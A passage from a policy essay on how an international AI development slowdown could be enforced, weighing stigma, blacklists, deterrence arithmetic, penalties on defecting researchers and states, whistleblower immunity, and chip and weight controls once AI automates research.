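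CAST could pressure these researchers because it helps decide what counts towards a scientific career in China. A conference has no such leverage over a researcher at a closed frontier lab, who may be forbidden to publish her best work anyway. If NeurIPS barred a lab that refused to slow down, the ban would mostly hurt the lab's employees who still publish, including its safety researchers. NeurIPS would do better to refuse papers that describe restricted methods, whoever wrote them. That would at least stop the conference from spreading those methods to labs that hadn't slowed down.

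The dispute also shows how quickly an exclusion can turn into a quarrel between countries. Chinese researchers who had no connection to Huawei or SMIC saw the rule as an attack on academic freedom. If a conference excluded labs for moving too fast and most of those labs were Chinese, Chinese scientists would probably see that as discrimination, and a slowdown that included China would need their cooperation.

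### What stigma can do that law cannot

The main argument for stigma is that it can apply to conduct the law can't prevent. California can't stop a researcher from joining a competitor, and no court can stop her from using her judgement there, but her former colleagues can disapprove of both. Their disapproval can also affect her before a government has written any rules, and it costs taxpayers nothing.

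Reputational pressure might work especially well on people who care about their standing in the field, and on labs that need to recruit them, as OpenAI's retreat over vested shares suggests. A few respected scientists could make it harder for a lab to recruit others by publicly refusing to work there.

But a rival lab can replace much of what a researcher loses. Her new colleagues admire her decision, and the lab can pay her extra for any embarrassment. Her former colleagues' disapproval may matter less to her every year.

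Stigma also tends to deter the people most likely to make a lab safer. Suppose 20 researchers are considering jobs at a lab that has refused to slow down, and the 10 who worry most about safety stay away because their friends would disapprove. The lab gets fewer recruits, which helps the slowdown, but the remaining recruits are the least likely to object to a dangerous experiment or report one. This is a serious drawback if the lab is close to building something dangerous.

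### Blacklists and dissent

Whether shunning is legal depends on who does it. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled for the organisers of a civil-rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi. The organisers had read out the names of people who broke the boycott, and the Court held that such speech was protected even if it embarrassed people into joining. American campaigners who published a truthful list of people working for a fast lab would probably be protected too, as long as they didn't threaten anyone.

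One lab can generally refuse to hire a researcher because of where she last worked, but if several labs agreed to refuse her, they would risk the same antitrust claims as companies that make no-poach agreements. In California, an employer that uses false statements to keep a former employee from getting another job commits a crime.

Blacklists are also easy to use against the wrong people. In 2009 Britain's data-protection regulator seized a secret file on more than 3,200 construction workers, which building companies had paid to consult before hiring. Some were in it because they had raised concerns about site safety. A list of AI researchers considered untrustworthy during a slowdown could easily include whistleblowers, or people who had argued in good faith that the slowdown was a mistake.

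It would be fairer to criticise specific decisions by a lab, and to shun individuals only for knowingly breaking a limit the profession had clearly accepted. Even then, the penalty should end when the person stops. A researcher who knows that her old colleagues will never work with her again has little reason to leave the faster lab, or to tell them what it is doing.

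## How large and how certain a penalty must be

Lost shares, lawsuits, prison and disgrace all deter people in the same basic way. A researcher will probably leave a slowed lab if she expects the move to bring her more than the penalty will cost. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this assumption. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The condition for deterrence is:

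chance of punishment × loss if punished > gain from breaking the rule

A researcher's gain from a violation is how much better off it makes her than her best lawful alternative. If a rival offers her $25 million and she could earn $5 million by staying, she gains $20 million. Her loss is everything the penalty takes from her, including money, freedom and future work. The chance of punishment depends on every step between the offence and the penalty. If the authorities have a 50% chance of noticing a violation, a 50% chance of then bringing a case and a 40% chance of winning it, the overall chance is 10%.

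The formula leaves out conscience, stigma, delay and mistaken beliefs about the risk. It is still useful for checking whether a penalty is anywhere near large enough.

### A researcher who gains $20 million

Suppose a researcher would gain $20 million by doing forbidden work for a rival and has a 10% chance of being punished. She would have to face a loss of $200 million to be deterred. If a court would take away the $20 million, that counts toward the total, and other penalties would have to make up the remaining $180 million.

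| Chance of punishment | Loss needed to outweigh a $20 million gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $200 million |
| 50% | $40 million |
| 90% | About $22 million |

Few researchers could pay a $200 million fine. Anthropic's IPO on 19 November 2026 made thousands of its employees millionaires, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, but a $20 million fine would already bankrupt most millionaires. Raising the fine to $200 million would add almost no deterrence, because they would have no more money to lose.

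Prison is the usual solution to this problem. If she would pay $10 million to avoid each year in prison, a 20-year sentence would be equivalent to the $200 million fine. Courts seldom impose sentences that long for this kind of offence. Linwei Ding's original convictions carried a maximum of 175 years, and he received less than one year.

The table also helps explain why companies rely on vesting. An employee who leaves has a close to 100% chance of losing unvested shares, so $20 million in shares is enough to offset a $20 million gain, unless the rival replaces them.

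### A firm whose value rises by 1%

The EU can impose the largest existing fine on frontier developers, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026. Three per cent of that is about $1 billion. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a 1% rise in its value would be worth $17.5 billion to its shareholders.

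If breaking a limit on development produced that rise, a fine of $1 billion would take back less than 6% of the gain, even if the company were certain to pay it. With a 50% chance of punishment, the fine would have to be $35 billion to offset the gain on average, more than Anthropic's revenue for the nine months.

The comparison is only about scale, since the EU's law doesn't forbid a company to build a stronger model. It also overstates the fine, because the EU bases the maximum on turnover in the previous financial year, when a company growing this fast was much smaller. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was only $2.5 billion.

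A rise in valuation is less secure than cash, however. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $97.17, 13% lower. Investors might also sell if they learned a regulator could withdraw the new model from sale. The power to stop a training run or close a market to it threatens a company this valuable much more than the fine does.

A legislature that preferred fines could set them in shares. In 1981 the American law professor John Coffee proposed making convicted companies hand over stock, so that the penalty would grow with the company's value. If the chance of punishment were 50%, a fine of a little over 2% of Anthropic's shares would outweigh a 1% rise in the company's value. Uber paid its settlement with Waymo in shares, which shows that such a transfer is practical.

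### Why certainty deters more than severity

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment, at least for someone indifferent to risk. In theory, a government could therefore save money by employing few inspectors and imposing ruinous penalties on the few offenders they caught, but the evidence on ordinary crime suggests this wouldn't work well.

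The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on deterrence in 2013. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his review by the US Justice Department's research institute, the NIJ, reports that the chance of getting caught deters people far more than even a very harsh punishment. Short prison sentences may deter, but lengthening sentences that are already long has a very modest effect at best.

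Nagin's later chapter *Deterrence* describes some of the better studies. In a randomised trial of ways to collect court-ordered fines, the threat of imminent jail made people much more likely to pay, even though the jail time would be short. Offenders in Florida face much heavier punishment once they turn 18, but researchers who examined individual crime histories found no clear drop in offending at that age.

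California's "three strikes" law, under which repeat offenders faced 25 years or more in prison, had a moderate effect. People one conviction away from that sentence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group. But the prison terms probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

Nagin's explanation is that an arrest brings its own punishment. Family and friends disapprove, and the person may lose a job, however light the sentence. He therefore thinks the chance of arrest matters more than anything that happens afterwards.

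This explanation may apply less well to AI researchers. If a researcher's new employer and colleagues admire her for leaving, she won't lose their respect by being investigated. Nagin's evidence also comes mostly from people unlike her, such as teenagers and repeat offenders. A wealthy professional with a lawyer may think harder about the maximum sentence than a car thief does, so severity could matter somewhat more in AI. Still, a regulator with a limited budget should probably pay for inspectors and informants before it asks for longer sentences.

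The trade-secret cases fit the pattern. Xuechen Li lost his place at OpenAI within weeks because of a temporary order, whereas Anthony Levandowski received his prison sentence years after joining Uber.

### Conscience, delay and mistaken beliefs

Many people obey laws they could safely break. A researcher who thinks a slowdown is fair may stay without any threat. But one who thinks it is a mistake may feel morally obliged to leave, and may be as hard to deter with money as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon were.

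Tyler's (2024) review for policymakers, *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, because few studies have measured it and some people would rather get a prison sentence over with. But delay clearly weakens a fine. To someone who discounts the future by 15% a year, a $200 million fine due in five years is equivalent to about $100 million today.

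Frontier researchers may discount the future even more steeply. Some expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, or to make their own skills worthless. Someone who believes this has little reason to worry about a fine or prison sentence that might follow six years of litigation.

People also act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. If a regulator catches half of all violators but keeps its cases secret, researchers may guess that it catches hardly anyone. NIJ notes that offenders tend to know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Researchers can ask a lawyer about the maximum sentence, but nobody can tell them the chance of getting caught under a law that no one has yet enforced. The first few cases would therefore strongly affect how likely researchers think they are to be caught.

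### Scher's estimate for a criminal ban

Scher offers one of the few estimates of how well penalties would work in AI. He expects a treaty that made frontier research a crime to reduce total effort on it to about 1–10% of the earlier level. He calls the figure informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. His reasons are that people and companies usually obey legal prohibitions, that the research would become shameful, and that investors would withdraw.

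Even if he is right, the remainder could matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so 1–10% would be 50 to 500 people. By comparison, DeepSeek's seven papers credited 356 people. Five hundred people scattered across dozens of countries would probably achieve little at the frontier, but a single government could gather them into one capable lab.

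Output might also fall by less than effort does. Under the earlier assumption that output grows with the square root of staff, a lab with 10% of its former staff and all its chips would still produce about 32% of its former output. With 1% of its staff, it would produce 10%. The treaty's chip controls are meant to bring output down by as much as effort.

### Three ways to help a rival

The chance of punishment depends heavily on how a researcher helps the rival. The figures here are guesses, chosen to show how much detection matters.

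| Conduct | Her gain | Chance of punishment | Loss needed to deter her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly takes a job | $20 million | 50% | $40 million |
| Advises in secret | $2 million | 2% | $100 million |
| Joins a secret state project | $20 million | 0.5% | $4 billion |

A researcher's open move to a new job is easy to detect, but what she does there is much harder to prove. A law restricting employment at certain labs would therefore be easier to enforce than one restricting certain kinds of research, but it would also apply to people whose work is harmless.

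A researcher at a slowed lab can advise a rival by video call in the evenings without leaving her job. In an hour she could explain which large experiments failed. The payment is the easiest part to trace, and Scher suggests that governments use financial intelligence to look for covert hiring and chip rentals. But the rival could promise her a job after the slowdown instead of paying her now. She gains a tenth as much as someone who openly changes jobs, but in the table the penalty needed to deter her is two and a half times as large.

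Secret state projects are harder still to find. Scher thinks AI research is more difficult to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a noticeable physical presence are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, though no member has ever done so. A similar right could help with AI.

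Inspectors have a better chance of detecting a secret programme because there are few leading researchers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a government might struggle to recruit top people into one without anyone noticing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Silence would be a weaker clue today, since frontier labs already keep much of their research private.

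### When a state protects the offender

A government that wants a researcher's help can pay her fines, refuse to extradite her and give her a new passport. Her chance of punishment then falls almost to zero, and no penalty aimed at her can be large enough to deter her. The government may also threaten her if she refuses, and then obeying the treaty could leave her worse off than breaking it.

Scher suggests that world leaders publicly declare that working on a covert project is a serious offence, even for someone following orders. This might give a reluctant scientist an argument for refusing, but a leader running a secret project could make the same declaration.

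The threat therefore has to target the government. Barnett writes that states must believe others will detect a violation and respond, in extreme cases with military force. He says leaders might be unwilling to commit to such a response, but that those worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably follow through. That is plausible for sanctions or a ban on chip sales, but much less plausible for an attack on a country with nuclear weapons.

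### Side effects of severe penalties

A severe penalty gives researchers a reason to leave before it applies. Governments usually debate a law for months, and anyone who fears it can move abroad in the meantime. Some inventors similarly left Michigan once employers there could enforce non-competes. Barnett warns that states expecting a global ban might also prepare for it by stockpiling chips.

A law can reduce this incentive by restricting work rather than departures. If it banned citizens from helping with large training runs in any country after a certain date, a researcher who had left a month earlier would also have to stop. Nobody would be punished for work done before that date. The law would do little about foreign researchers who had already gone home.

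Safety researchers could face the same penalties as the people they are trying to restrain, because they also train and test powerful models, and some join fast-moving labs to make those labs safer. Scher acknowledges that well-meaning governments could write restrictions badly and damage research they meant to allow.

Large penalties make wrongful convictions more harmful. Suppose a safety researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that a court will wrongly convict her under a law with a $200 million penalty. Her expected loss is $2 million, which may well be more than the job would pay her. The law would then deter her from doing legal work. A capabilities researcher with $20 million to gain and a 5% chance of punishment would still break the law, because the expected penalty is only $10 million.

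Penalties can also deter whistleblowers. The people who know most about a covert project are usually those working on it, and reporting it means admitting to a crime. In the earlier example, a covert team of 40 had about a 55% chance of exposure within a year. If doubling the penalty frightened members enough to halve each one's chance of reporting, the chance of exposure would fall to 33%, and each member's expected loss would rise by only about a fifth. In a team of five, the expected loss would hardly change.

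Competition authorities in the United States and the European Union can waive the fine for the first company that confesses to a cartel, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. A slowdown law could offer similar immunity to the first person who reports a secret project, even if that person helped to run it. The public might dislike letting an offender go free, but without the offer, the authorities might never learn of the offence.

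### When AI systems do the research

Penalties on researchers matter less if AI systems do most of the research. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that its growing use of AI in its own research might make its models improve too quickly for its safety work to keep up, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how much of the research is automated.

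Automation might reduce the value of poaching. In the earlier calculation, a lab with 100 researchers became about 9.5% faster by recruiting 20 more. If AI systems already did the work of another 900 researchers, the same 20 recruits would make the lab only about 1% faster.

That result assumes that AI systems can replace researchers. If the systems still need expert supervision, the gain could remain near 9.5%, provided that each recruit can direct as many of them as existing staff do and the lab has enough chips. Leading researchers might become more valuable for a time, because each would direct far more work. Poaching could therefore get worse before automation makes it unimportant, and nobody knows how long that period would last.

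Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once AI systems can do the research without supervision. A defector's most valuable possession would then be a copy of the model's weights. Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a copy needs only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

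Developers make many copies of a model during training, and no one has found a reliable way to prove to another country that all of them have been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks it would be much easier to prevent a dangerous model's training than to control the model afterwards.

Governments would have to rely mostly on chip controls for this. Barnett recommends building location trackers into new chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, so governments can track new ones fairly easily. Smuggled chips and chips at military sites are harder to find.

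Limits on the size of training runs would also weaken as algorithms improve. The improvement may be much faster than the threefold yearly gain cited in the MIRI draft. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need only 10^24 a little over a year from now.

Governments could also try to prevent the training of models that can do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, that a treaty might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of AI research. Labs would have a strong commercial reason to resist. Much of Anthropic's revenue, which reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, comes from customers who use its models for coding.

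Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. It also doesn't interfere with anyone's right to leave a country. But AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on ordinary computers. Inspectors would have to watch nearly every cluster capable of running them.

Some penalties on individuals would still be useful, particularly for employees who steal weights and dealers who sell chips illegally. Presumably few people at a lab can copy its best model, and the lab can record each time they do. Punishment could therefore be much more certain for employees who steal weights than for researchers who change jobs, although it would come too late if the weights had already reached a rival.
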